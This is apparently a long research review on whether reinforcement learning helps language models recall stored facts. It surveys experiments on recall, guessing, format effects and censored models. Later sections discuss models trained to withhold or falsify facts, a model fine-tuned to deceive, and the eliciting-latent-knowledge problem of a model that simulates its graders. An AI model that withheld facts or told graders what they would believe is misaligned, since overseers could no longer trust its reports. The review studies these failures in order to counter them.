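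This can't fully explain the VAKE result, because the fact-writing stage used the same kind of prompt and its gain remained. But in that stage, the policy earned its reward by adding facts missing from the prompt. In the answering stage, it could also earn more by reading the prompt better.

Retrieved context can also distort a comparison by making the untrained model worse. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the right answer from a search index, and all the models tested did worse with this index than with no search. MiniMax M2.5's score, which counts a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. VAKE also removes the answer from its retrieved triples, so some of its gain could come from learning to ignore unhelpful clues.

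The retrieved triples show no sign of distracting the untrained model on 2WikiMultihopQA, where they raised its score from 24.2% to 27.6%. Ten triples in a prompt are also much less distracting than a long search through misleading documents. Ying and colleagues give no scores without retrieved triples for the other question sets, and none of their main results removes both the retrieved triples and the policy's own triples.

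### Results on unfamiliar question sets

A policy that has become better at recall generally should also do better on questions unlike those it was trained on. Ying and colleagues took the policies trained on HotpotQA and tested them on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions mostly need one fact, and on Bamboogle, whose questions need several. The retrieved triples stayed in the prompt. The table shows average percentages over the four sets.

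| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 27.6 | 28.9 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| RECITE prompt | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO, with reasoning | 32.5 | 39.6 |
| VAKE, fact-writing stage, triples inserted | 33.9 | 36.2 |
| VAKE, both stages, with reasoning | 38.9 | 41.4 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, VAKE beat RECITE, a prompt that asks the model to recite a passage before it answers, by 0.7 points. RECITE scored higher on Natural Questions, 34.8% to 33.2%. VAKE led on Bamboogle by 41.6% to 40.8%, a difference of one question if the set has 125, as the scores suggest. For this model, VAKE's two stages of training did about as well on new question sets as prompting alone.

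VAKE's lead on Qwen3-8B is clearer, but most of the improvement over direct answers came from reasoning. The untrained model gained 10.4 points by reasoning before answering, and VAKE's training added another 2.1.

Results from the ordinary GRPO baseline bear more directly on removing elicited facts. On TriviaQA, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 50.9% when it answered directly and 60.1% with reasoning. After GRPO it scored 61.4% directly and 61.2% with reasoning, so reasoning no longer improved its score. Natural Questions and PopQA showed the same pattern. On Bamboogle, however, the trained model scored 16.8% directly and 40.8% with reasoning.

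This would be expected if training makes single facts easier to state but the model still has to write out its reasoning to combine them. The low direct score on Bamboogle also suggests that the model did no hidden reasoning in the direct tests. But the result may not generalize, because Qwen2.5-7B's direct score on TriviaQA hardly changed, from 51.6% to 51.8%.

### Models that write the facts and answer too

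In Crystal, Liu and colleagues trained one model to write a statement and then answer a question from it, without any retrieved context. When asked what comes from cows, the model wrote "Cows produce milk" and chose "nutritious fluid". They also trained T5 models of the same size to answer the same questions directly. Crystal scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than these models on question sets used in training and 2.0 to 4.3 points higher on new ones.

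That comparison involves two separately trained models, so it doesn't show how Crystal would do without its statements. The training program computes something close to this, because the reward subtracts the model's score without a statement. Reporting Crystal's accuracy without statements would have been easy and informative.

Crystal probably depends on its statements more than VAKE's policy does, because its developers left out any training on direct answers in case the model learned to bypass the statements. When they added such training to the 770-million-parameter model before reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 65.4%, close to the 65.1% of the model that only answers directly. But Crystal doesn't always use what it writes. It once wrote that an anemometer measures wind speed and direction, then answered that the device measures air pressure.

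Crystal is also weak evidence about eliciting stored facts. Around two-thirds or more of its advantage on familiar question sets came before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate statements from GPT-3, some of which may have contained facts that were new to it. Crystal can also combine the answers it reaches from several statements, which may help even when no single statement does.

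SSRL's imitation search is a newer method of this kind. Fan and colleagues found that it averaged 35.2% exact matches over six question sets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 26.5% for training with free reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 43.1% and 38.6%.

They then replaced up to three of the model's invented search results with real ones. The smaller model improved to 41.9%, but the larger one fell to 35.5%. On TriviaQA, the larger model dropped from 62.6% to 50.6%, so its invented results were more useful than the real ones. It may have used real results poorly because it had never trained with them. Replacing the invented results is also a milder test than removing them, because the model still has text to read before it answers.

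### Training retrieved text into the weights

Other research also aims for gains that last without the evidence, but starts with text from outside the model. Context distillation, for example, trains a model to answer without a text as it would have with the text in its prompt. According to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), its main drawback is that every new text needs its own round of training.

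In Cortex, a frozen model reads a text, writes questions about it and answers them. An updated copy then learns, without seeing the text, to match those answers and the internal activations that produced them. Zhang and colleagues used this method to change 50 facts, one after another, in a 14-billion-parameter model. The model kept 88.9% of the benefit of having the facts in its prompt and 99.8% of its performance on other tests.

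That rate is about twice VAKE's on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but the two measure different things. Cortex trains on the facts it is tested on, while VAKE's policy is tested on questions that were not in its training, so any gain it keeps must carry over from other questions. The changed facts in Cortex also came from the supplied text, so a high consolidation rate there shows that the model learned new facts, whereas the same rate for elicited facts would show that existing knowledge had become easier to use.

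The distinction is less clear when the outside text covers facts the model may already hold. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen Mistral-7B model retrieved Wikipedia passages and recorded how they changed its predictions. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter add-on to make similar changes without the passages. The add-on raised average token F1 across five question sets from 32.8% to 34.5%. In a separate count over 38,627 questions, it corrected 704 wrong answers and changed 381 right answers to wrong ones.

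Mistral had probably seen much of Wikipedia in its original training, so some of those 704 corrections may be facts it had stored but failed to recall. The renamed functions in SE-Bench avoid this ambiguity because no model could have learned the names beforehand. Standard GRPO taught the model none of the new names, even when it was trained on solutions written with access to the manual. This makes it less likely that VAKE's policy learned many new facts through GRPO, though a meaningless name is an extreme case. A real answer to which the model already assigns some probability should be much easier to reinforce.

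### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could start by using WikiProfile's lead-in texts to sort test facts into those the untrained model encodes but can't recall and those it doesn't encode. They would add some invented facts as a control. Next, they would train two copies of the model on the same questions for the same number of steps, one to write facts for a frozen answerer and the other to answer directly. No test fact should appear in a training question or in a triple that the policy wrote during training.

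Each copy, along with the untrained model, would then take the same test in four versions: with retrieved context, with elicited facts, with both, and with neither. In the versions without elicited facts, the model would have to answer immediately. If training a copy to write facts makes stored facts easier to recall, that copy should beat the untrained model when given neither, mainly on facts the model had already encoded. If it improves only when it can write facts first, training has taught it a way to search its memory that it still needs to use each time.

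Training a third copy of the policy could show whether the gains come from writing related facts or only from practice at writing answers. A program would delete every triple containing the reference answer before passing the rest to the frozen answerer. The policy could then earn a reward only by writing facts that lead to the answer, so any improvement in its direct answers would be hard to attribute to practice at writing them.

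The test would have to be larger than those used for VAKE. If the untrained model gets about 25% of questions right, researchers would need roughly 7,000 questions to detect a 2-point gain reliably, assuming the two models' errors are independent. They would need fewer if the models tended to miss the same questions.

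## Recovered facts, newly learned facts and better guesses

When a model answers more questions correctly after training, it may have become better at recalling facts it already stored. But the training questions may also have taught it new facts, shown it what kind of answer a question set expects, or made it better at guessing. More than one of these can be true of the same model. They predict gains in different places:

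| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Recovery of stored facts | Gains on facts the untrained model encodes, even if no training question covers them |
| New facts | Gains on facts in the training questions, but not on unrelated ones |
| Expected answers | Gains that shrink when the grader is lenient or the prompt includes examples of good answers |
| Better guessing | Gains on questions with few plausible answers, even about facts the model never stored |

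### Testing for new facts

Researchers can test whether a gain in accuracy comes from newly learned facts by keeping the test facts out of the training questions. Yang and colleagues did this and accuracy still rose, so newly learned facts can't explain most of their gain.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi ran a similar test with supervised fine-tuning, using answers that are almost impossible to guess. The answers were codes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of 39,354 biological terms in which "mitochondrion" is GO:0005739. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 400 codes for 20 passes and tested it on 400 others. It could already give the right code for 21 of these before training. Of the remaining 379, it gave the right code for 22 (5.8%) after at least one of the 20 passes.

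Before training, the model had produced the right code at least once in 50 samples for about 40 of those 379 terms. The gains were concentrated in this group and negligible elsewhere, as expected if training recovers facts the model already had. The model also lost facts, so the overall benefit was smaller than these gains suggest. Of the 43 codes it knew at the start across both sets, it got 24 wrong at some point during training, and most of those were codes it was not training on.

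### Training on facts the model could not produce

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the structured prompts for medical and patent codes, also tested whether reinforcement learning on one group of facts improves recall of another. They took 5,000 PopQA questions and counted how often the subject and the answer appear close together in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. They then selected two sets of questions that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly three times out of three:

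- **Training:** 731 questions whose subject and answer never appear together in Dolma. They ask about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors.
- **Test:** 208 questions whose subject and answer appear together more than 100 times. They ask about other things, mainly composers, parents and capitals.

The model had probably seen the test facts many times, so its wrong answers were likely recall failures. After GRPO on the training questions, it answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 1.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 7.1% correctly after GRPO and 0.6% after supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves access to knowledge already in the weights.

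They also varied the training method to find out which part of it matters.

| Training method | When the model writes new answers | Test questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Never | 1.0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | Once, before training | 2.4% |
| GRPO | Once, before training | 3.4% |
| GRPO | Once per pass through the data | 7.7% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | Before every update | 9.6% |
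| GRPO | Before every update | 10.1% |

Most of the gain came from training on newly generated answers. Learning from wrong answers, which GRPO does and rejection fine-tuning doesn't, made little difference, although Yang and colleagues credit it with part of reinforcement learning's success. The two results may be compatible, because their version of rejection fine-tuning generated new answers less often. The test was also too small to settle the matter. GRPO answered only one more question correctly than the best version of rejection fine-tuning, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +5 points.

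The 10.1% is 21 questions, and training may not account for all of them. The model started at 0% only because the researchers had chosen questions it failed. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time fails three attempts in a row 73% of the time, so the untrained model might have answered a few of these questions correctly on another attempt. The low score after supervised fine-tuning suggests that this effect is small, but retesting the untrained model would give a better baseline.

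The training may have rewarded recall, guessing or both. If the model had never seen the training facts, it could earn a reward only by guessing. About 22% of the training questions ask for a genre, which is fairly easy to guess. But the model may have seen some of these facts, since their absence from Dolma doesn't show that they were absent from Qwen3's own training text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are only a proxy.

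The reward also gave full credit if an acceptable answer appeared anywhere in the response, so the policy could benefit from naming several candidates. If the researchers scored the test the same way, some of the 21 successes may be lists that included the right name.

Of the 208 test questions, 25 ask for an occupation, religion, sport or country. A policy that had learned to give the most common answer could get a fair number of these right. Another 100 ask for a composer, which is much harder to guess. If most of the 21 successes were on composer questions, that would be good evidence of recovery, so a breakdown by question type would be very useful.

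### Deeper searches and changes inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also tested models that companies had already released. They asked DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, for the nearest common ancestor of two entries in a hierarchy. In the classification used by DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, the nearest common ancestor of softball leagues and mixed martial arts leagues is sports leagues. That question has a depth of 2 because each entry is one step from the ancestor. For psychologists and cultivated plant varieties, the nearest common ancestor is eukaryotes, a total of five steps from the two entries.

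The researchers scored each model's path from 0 to 1. Half the score is the F1 for the entries the model named, and half is the share of the true path it gave in the right order. On patent codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 at depth 2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.725, but R1 was ahead from depth 4 and led by 0.107 at depth 6. The pattern on DBpedia was similar but weaker. V3 led by 0.083 at depth 2, and R1 led by 0.054 at depth 6.

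This fits the idea that reasoning models are better at long searches through what they know, but it doesn't explain why R1 did worse on the shallow patent questions, and there were only 20 patent questions at each depth. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning. Because the test covers recalling chains of facts, it gives little evidence about why a model becomes better at stating a single fact without reasoning.

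They also looked for changes inside Qwen2.5-32B. For 100 medical codes, they gave each version of the model a question ("What is the description of the medical code 87.15 in ICD9PROC?") and a statement that included the answer. They then used cosine similarity to compare the versions' activations at the last token in each layer. A similarity of 1 means that two sets of activations point in the same direction.

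The instruction-tuned version stayed close to the original, with an average similarity of 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. A version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was less similar, at 0.808 for questions and 0.892 for statements. Questions changed more than statements in all the versions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this later training mainly changes how a model processes questions and leaves its stored facts intact.

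The comparison can't establish that much, because the statement contains the answer. Two models could process it in the same way even if neither had stored the fact. False statements about the same codes would be a useful control. If they produced equally high similarities, the result would not be evidence of stored facts. The model also prepares its reply at the end of a question, so a change in its style of answering or guessing could show up there too.

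### Learning how to respond to a request

Experiments with invented facts, which a model can only have learned from the experiment's training data, provide some evidence that a model can store a fact in its weights and still be unable to recall it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages.

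In the first stage, both copies learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies learned the capitals of 1,000 new countries, using statements only. The researchers then tested 300 of the new facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to five kinds of request.

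| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Both copies had learned the new capitals about equally well, but one could hardly state them unless the request matched its training sentences. Four times as much training in the second stage did not help with the "- Capital of X:" form.

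Jang and colleagues then showed that the missing answers were in the weights. They gave the "- Capital of X:" request to the copy trained only on statements, but replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful request. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. It was still 95.1% when the replacement state came from a request about a different country, so that state wasn't simply supplying the answer.

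The model learns much the same thing from a form of request whichever facts are used to teach it. Jang and colleagues repeated the first stage with the wrong capital for every country, and average accuracy on the "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:" forms still rose from 1.2% to 68.1%. With currencies instead of capitals, accuracy reached 94.4%.

This blurs the line between recovering facts and learning what kind of answer to give, since here learning to handle a form of request made the facts accessible. It also suggests a control for reinforcement learning, in which a second policy is rewarded for any answer of the right type and format, correct or not. That policy's gains would not come from practice at recalling true answers.

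The effect is probably much smaller in the models that Yang and colleagues trained. Those models had already seen huge numbers of questions during instruction tuning, so the question form was not new to them. Even without help, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60.3% on the "- Capital of X:" form. The benefit in Pythia was also narrow. Accuracy improved much less on "X's capital is" than on "- Capital of X:", which differs only by a dash from one of the five training forms, "Capital of A: B". Jang and colleagues used supervised training and taught the forms before the facts, whereas reinforcement learning comes after a model has learned its facts.

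### When fine-tuning makes known facts harder to state

The reverse also happens. *Knowing but Not Saying* traces the drop in TriviaQA scores to fine-tuning on medical exam questions, with training responses that each gave the chosen option and an explanation. The drop was even larger for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, whose exact-match score on the full TriviaQA test fell from 30.6% to 1.0%.

The researchers examined 300 questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning but not afterwards. In 77.3% of these cases, the answer was in the wrong format or too long, for example because the model gave the right answer and then kept explaining. Adding four examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300, so the examples must have fixed at least 38 of the 68 cases that the researchers had not attributed to format or length. Some of those were also right answers that exact-match scoring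 counted as wrong.

A change of format can make a model appear to gain facts, just as the opposite change can make it appear to lose them. Most of Ma and Hewitt's 27-point gain on TriviaQA came from such a change and disappeared under more lenient scoring. Yang and colleagues used a judge that accepts different wordings, which reduces the problem, but they tested their models without examples in the prompt. Giving the untrained model a few sample questions and answers would show how much of their gain a better prompt could achieve.

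Other losses are not caused by format. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 2024 finding by Gekhman and others that fine-tuning on new facts makes a model give false answers to questions it used to get right. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it did not know, then tested it on other facts it had known.

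In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format and got up to 93% of the test facts right. As it then learned the unknown facts, its score fell by about 15 points. When it trained only on known facts, it finished at 95.8%, so the drop came from learning the unknown facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

Confusion between similar names seems to cause much of the problem. After learning that an invented town called "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. But when the invented places had names like "Loc_fcfb42", learning even a million new facts did almost no harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

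In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on facts outside the training questions rose after reinforcement learning. This is a further reason to doubt that reinforcement learning works mainly by teaching new facts, which would likely make the model lose some others.

Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to separate learning a task from learning facts. When they updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it still got 93.1% of the test facts right. Researchers could try the same restriction with reinforcement learning. If most of the gain remained, newly learned facts would be unlikely to explain it.

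### How far results from physics and mathematics apply

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang divides the improvement in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

gain = finishing + reliability + reach.

On physics problems, the 20 models gained an average of 1.7 points from answering before the token limit (finishing), 2.6 points from being right more often on problems the original model could sometimes solve (reliability), and 0.3 points from solving problems the original model got wrong in all eight attempts (reach).

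The calculation of reach also allows for luck. Suppose the original model fails 20 of 100 problems in all eight attempts, and the trained model solves 10% of its attempts at those 20. This adds 2 points to reach. If the trained model fails 15 problems in all eight attempts, and the original solves 8% of its attempts at those 15, this subtracts 1.2 points. Reach is then 0.8. The same correction would improve estimates of how many seemingly unreachable facts training brings out, because it would subtract the facts that become unreachable.

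Yang also examined why training improves reliability. In a random sample of 40 problems that a trained model solved more often than the original model, 12 of the improvements were due to the form of the answer or how the program graded it. In 26 of the other cases, a language model identified the step responsible for the improvement, and each of these steps also appeared in the original model's attempts.

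These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mainly makes better use of what a model can already do, but they don't directly apply to facts. A model may work out a physics answer from principles it knows, but it can't derive the name of the 10th King of Nepal from anything else it knows. This suggests that reinforcement learning should bring out even fewer new facts than new solutions. However, a short factual answer is easier to guess than the result of a long calculation.

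The two kinds of training also transfer differently. In a small experiment by Yang, repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not help with 293 other hard problems. Training on hard factual questions did clearly improve answers to other questions. The model therefore learns something more general than the individual facts, which is consistent with easier recall but also with a better sense of what to answer.

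### Controlling for better guesses

The lack of any real gain on SimpleQA is consistent with models recovering facts they had already stored, because models of this size probably never stored most of the facts it tests. But better guessing would not have raised the score much either, because most of the answers are names, dates and numbers that are hard to guess. The convergence of the pass@k curves also fits both explanations, because 256 samples would include many lucky guesses on questions with few plausible answers.

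Other results suggest that guessing is not the main cause. PopQA includes questions about genres, sports and religions, where guessing should help most, but the gains on PopQA were less than half as large as on Natural Questions. Training also corrected some answers on questions where the right answer had never appeared in 128 samples. If those questions had only a few plausible answers, the right one would usually have appeared by chance.

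The large gain on Natural Questions may also come from the policy learning which kind of answer the dataset usually uses as its reference. Many of the questions have several reasonable answers but only one reference answer. For example, the reference answer for the shuttle launch site is "florida". Recovery still seems the best explanation for most of the improvement, since the gains carry over to other question sets, but measuring its share would require better controls.

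Researchers could begin with a calculation on answers they have already collected. For each type of question, let m(a) be how often the model gives answer a, and r(a) how often a is the reference answer. If the model's answers had no connection to the particular person or place in the question, its expected accuracy would be

chance accuracy = Σ m(a) × r(a), summed over all answers a.

Suppose 60% of the athletes in a test play football, and training makes the model answer "football" 90% of the time instead of 50%. Ignoring the other sports, its accuracy from guessing could rise from 30% to 54%, a gain of 24 points, without the model recalling anything about any athlete. Yang and colleagues' filter doesn't prevent this, because it removed test questions that shared a fact with the training questions, but not those that shared a type of answer.

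That calculation would miss guesses based on clues in the question, such as an Italian surname. A better control would be questions about facts from after the model's original training, matched by type to the other test questions. The model can't have stored those facts, so any improvement on these questions must come from guessing or from working the answer out.

Researchers could then compare that improvement with the gain on facts the untrained model encodes. Calderon and colleagues made a similar comparison for thinking, which recovered a much larger share of encoded facts than of facts the model didn't encode. They acknowledge that this pattern alone doesn't rule out inference, because a model may also know more about the subjects whose facts it encodes. Researchers making the new comparison would therefore need to match the two groups of facts by how familiar their subjects are. They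 would also need to give the untrained model a few sample answers so that differences in format don't count as recall.

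## Withheld facts and questions without a known answer

Training a model to recall facts assumes that the model will state a fact if it can recall it, and that someone already has the right answer to check against. The first assumption fails when developers have trained the model not to state certain facts. The second fails for questions that nobody can yet answer, including some of the questions people most want to ask an AI system.

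### Models trained to withhold facts

Casademunt and colleagues studied open-weight models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse, deflect or give false answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. In most earlier studies, researchers trained models to hide something and then tried to elicit it, but such artificial secrets may be unusually easy to find.

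GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 censored subjects. The researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. To build a list of true facts, they had GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these subjects, answer each question 20 times. A fact went on the list if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and another model confirmed it. The list has more than 1,500 facts, including candles and the image of "Tank Man" for a question about symbols that people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests.

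Each model answered every question ten times, and Gemini 3 Flash marked each listed fact as stated, contradicted or not mentioned. The table shows the average percentage of facts that an answer stated, and the percentage of answers that contradicted at least one fact.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: facts stated | Qwen3-32B: answers with a contradiction | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a contradiction |
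|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 36.6 | 14.1 | 45.4 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 57.2 | 35.2 | 17.3 | 36.2 |
| Truthful answers to other questions in the prompt | 72.3 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 48.4 |
| Continuing a text outside the chat format | 53.5 | 16.9 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Honesty training on other subjects | 55.4 | 32.9 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 82.0 | 3.9 | 82.0 | 3.9 |

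Methods that gave the models no information about the censored subjects still brought out the facts, which is the strongest evidence that the models hold them. Over ten answers, the original Qwen3-VL-8B stated 26% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. Honesty training on data that did not cover the censored subjects raised this to 73%. Data written by the censored models generally worked better than data from Western models, so the models were not picking up the facts from a Western model.

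Guessing and longer answers could explain a little of the increase. A model could easily guess candles as a symbol of remembrance, but it could not easily guess Tank Man.

No method removed all the false statements. With truthful examples in the prompt, a fifth of Qwen3-32B's answers still contradicted a listed fact. The same examples led Qwen3-VL-8B to state more than twice as many facts, but slightly more of its answers contradicted a listed fact. Some of those errors may be ordinary ignorance, since the model is small. The prompting methods worked at least as well in much larger models. Truthful examples cut the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers with a contradiction from 37.6% to 13.1%, and prompting without the chat format cut it to 5.6%. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share fell from 43.8% to 31.0% with truthful examples and to 13.8% without the chat format.

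These methods may work by disrupting the model's habit of withholding facts rather than by making it more honest, since filling the prompt with random chat exchanges and training on ordinary chat data also helped.

### Telling withholding from failed recall

A model's answer may not show whether it is withholding a fact or failing to recall it. Thinking affects the two cases differently. It corrected many of the recall failures in WikiProfile, but on the censored questions, Qwen3-32B's average score for accuracy and completeness was 42.8 out of 100 without thinking and 42.1 with it. Writing out related facts doesn't help much if the model has learned to avoid the conclusion.

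Another clue is whether the model rejects its own false answer. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and only 8% of the truthful ones. In the *Inside-Out* example, by contrast, Gemma 2 rated its wrong answer about the Volvo bus as highly as a right one. The result also depends heavily on how researchers ask. When asked directly whether its last answer was inaccurate, Qwen3-VL-8B said yes for 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones.

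The subjects on which a model fails can also help show whether it is withholding a fact or failing to recall it. Recall failures are more common for rare facts and reverse questions, whereas *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds that refusals in Chinese-developed models follow political distinctions. Researchers could therefore pair each sensitive question with one about an equally obscure but politically neutral event. If the model answers the neutral questions reliably and the sensitive ones falsely, poor recall is an unlikely explanation.

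None of these signs is enough alone. Thinking also leaves some ordinary recall failures uncorrected, and a few unrelated examples in the prompt can also fix formatting errors, as they did in *Knowing but Not Saying*.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers know the right answers to the questions they ask censored models. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a model to report what it knows when the people training it can't check its answers. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners see the vault through a camera and train the system to answer questions about what is happening there.

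Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault. The table compares a model that reports its latent knowledge with one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe.

| What happens | Reports what it knows | Reports what the viewer would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect copy | No | Yes |

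The owners can confidently grade only cases like those in the top two rows, where both models earn the same reward, so the training data doesn't favour the honest model. Christiano and colleagues call the honest model the direct translator and the other the human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

Grading errors make the problem worse. Suppose a list of 100 reference answers contains two mistakes. A model that gives every true answer earns 98 points, while one that predicts the listed answers earns 100. If GRPO samples eight answers to one of the two affected questions, and six are true while two repeat the mistake, the true answers get an advantage of −0.58 and the mistaken ones +1.73, so training pushes the model away from a fact it was already stating.

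A mild version of this probably happens in ordinary recall training. A policy that learns to answer the space shuttle question with "Florida" rather than the name of a launch pad has learned something about which answers the grader accepts. This is harmless there because both answers are true.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. A sufficiently capable and well-informed model is truthful whenever it is honest, which is a reason to train honesty by rewarding true answers. But if the grader makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, the model that earns the most reward in every situation simulates the grader.

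Perfect grading during training doesn't remove the risk. A training method that has no preference among equally capable models may still produce the simulator if the grader would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. For example, if an engineer correctly labels code as working or faulty, the trained model may judge new code by whether it works or by whether the engineer would spot the fault.

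The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong. In practice, neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and reporting what it knows may be simpler for a model than simulating a person, which would make training less likely to go wrong. The theorem also covers only methods that depend on a model's behaviour, not those that examine its internal states.

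The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, sees the core difficulty as mapping an AI system's model of the world onto a human's. Factual recall avoids this difficulty because a king's name means much the same in both models. A future system's understanding of physics or biology, however, may have no simple human equivalent.

### Rewards without reference answers

Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers removes the need for reference answers. The simplest version is majority voting, but Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found that 60% of the wrong answers on four sets of financial questions were highly consistent. Voting would be especially bad for withheld facts. Over ten answers, the original Qwen3-VL-8B contradicted 44% of the listed facts more often than it stated them, so rewarding the majority view would often strengthen the censorship.

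Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used agreement across different questions instead. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a model label a large set of claims as true or false and looks for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(label of a claim | all the other claims and labels) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A label fits well if the model could predict it from the others. The penalty for contradictions prevents trivial solutions, such as calling every claim true. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on the result.

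On TruthfulQA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way matched one trained on the correct labels, while an 8-billion-parameter model fell somewhat short. The models judged answers they were given, which is easier than producing a fact from memory.

The method finds a pattern that is already natural to the model, which need not be the truth. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance at finding it. A greater worry is that some other pattern may be more natural to the model than truth. Labels that follow an official account of history, or what most people believe, can also be consistent and easy to predict from one another.

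Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found such failures in practice. They tested a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, along with several kinds of probe. When they added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Nearly all the methods sorted statements from politicians and others by political leaning, even when the researchers prompted the model to judge whether the statements were true.

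The methods also produced about the same confidence on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had the right answers, so the same failures would go unnoticed on questions that nobody can check.

Another approach rewards a model for an answer that helps predict what other models say. In the method of Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a small model estimates the probability of another model's answer with and without seeing the answer under evaluation:

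reward = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

If one model's answer raises the probability of another model's answer from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. The calculation resembles MAVEN's value of evidence, but uses another model's answer instead of the reference answer. A well-informed answer should help predict both what other informed models will say and where less informed ones will go wrong. Training on this reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when the researchers fine-tuned it to deceive. The model that computed the probabilities had only 135 million parameters.

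Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start from the same expectations, no model gains by being dishonest while the others are honest. With different expectations, this still holds approximately for a large and varied group. But the guarantee concerns honesty, so it doesn't correct a mistake that all the models share. If every model in the group is censored in the same way, one censored answer will predict the others very well.

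In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model with an unreliable grader and stated in the prompt how easily the grader could be swayed. The grader gave some reward for agreeing with a user's wrong sums. The researchers then tested the model with a prompt describing a grader that could not be swayed. The model accepted 22% of wrong sums on average, compared with 48% after ordinary training. However, three of the nine runs failed, and the task was adding one-digit numbers. The method also requires developers to know where their grader is weak.

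### Reading internal states

A probe might reveal what a model believes even when its answer doesn't. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, trained a probe called LOVER without labels showing which answers were correct. LOVER samples ten solutions to a question and scores each from the model's activations. Training pushes the scores to follow three rules: a solution can't be both true and false, solutions with the same final answer should get the same score, and exactly one final answer is right.

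Across their tests, LOVER reached about 95% of the accuracy of a version trained on correct answers. On HotpotQA, though, it beat majority voting by only 2.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.1 for a Mistral model, and did 0.7 points worse for Qwen2.5-7B. The rule that one answer must be right is also a problem for recall. Wang and colleagues justify it by noting that Qwen2.5's ten samples included a right answer for 91% of a set of school mathematics problems. For obscure facts, all ten samples are often wrong, and the rule would still teach the probe to pick one.

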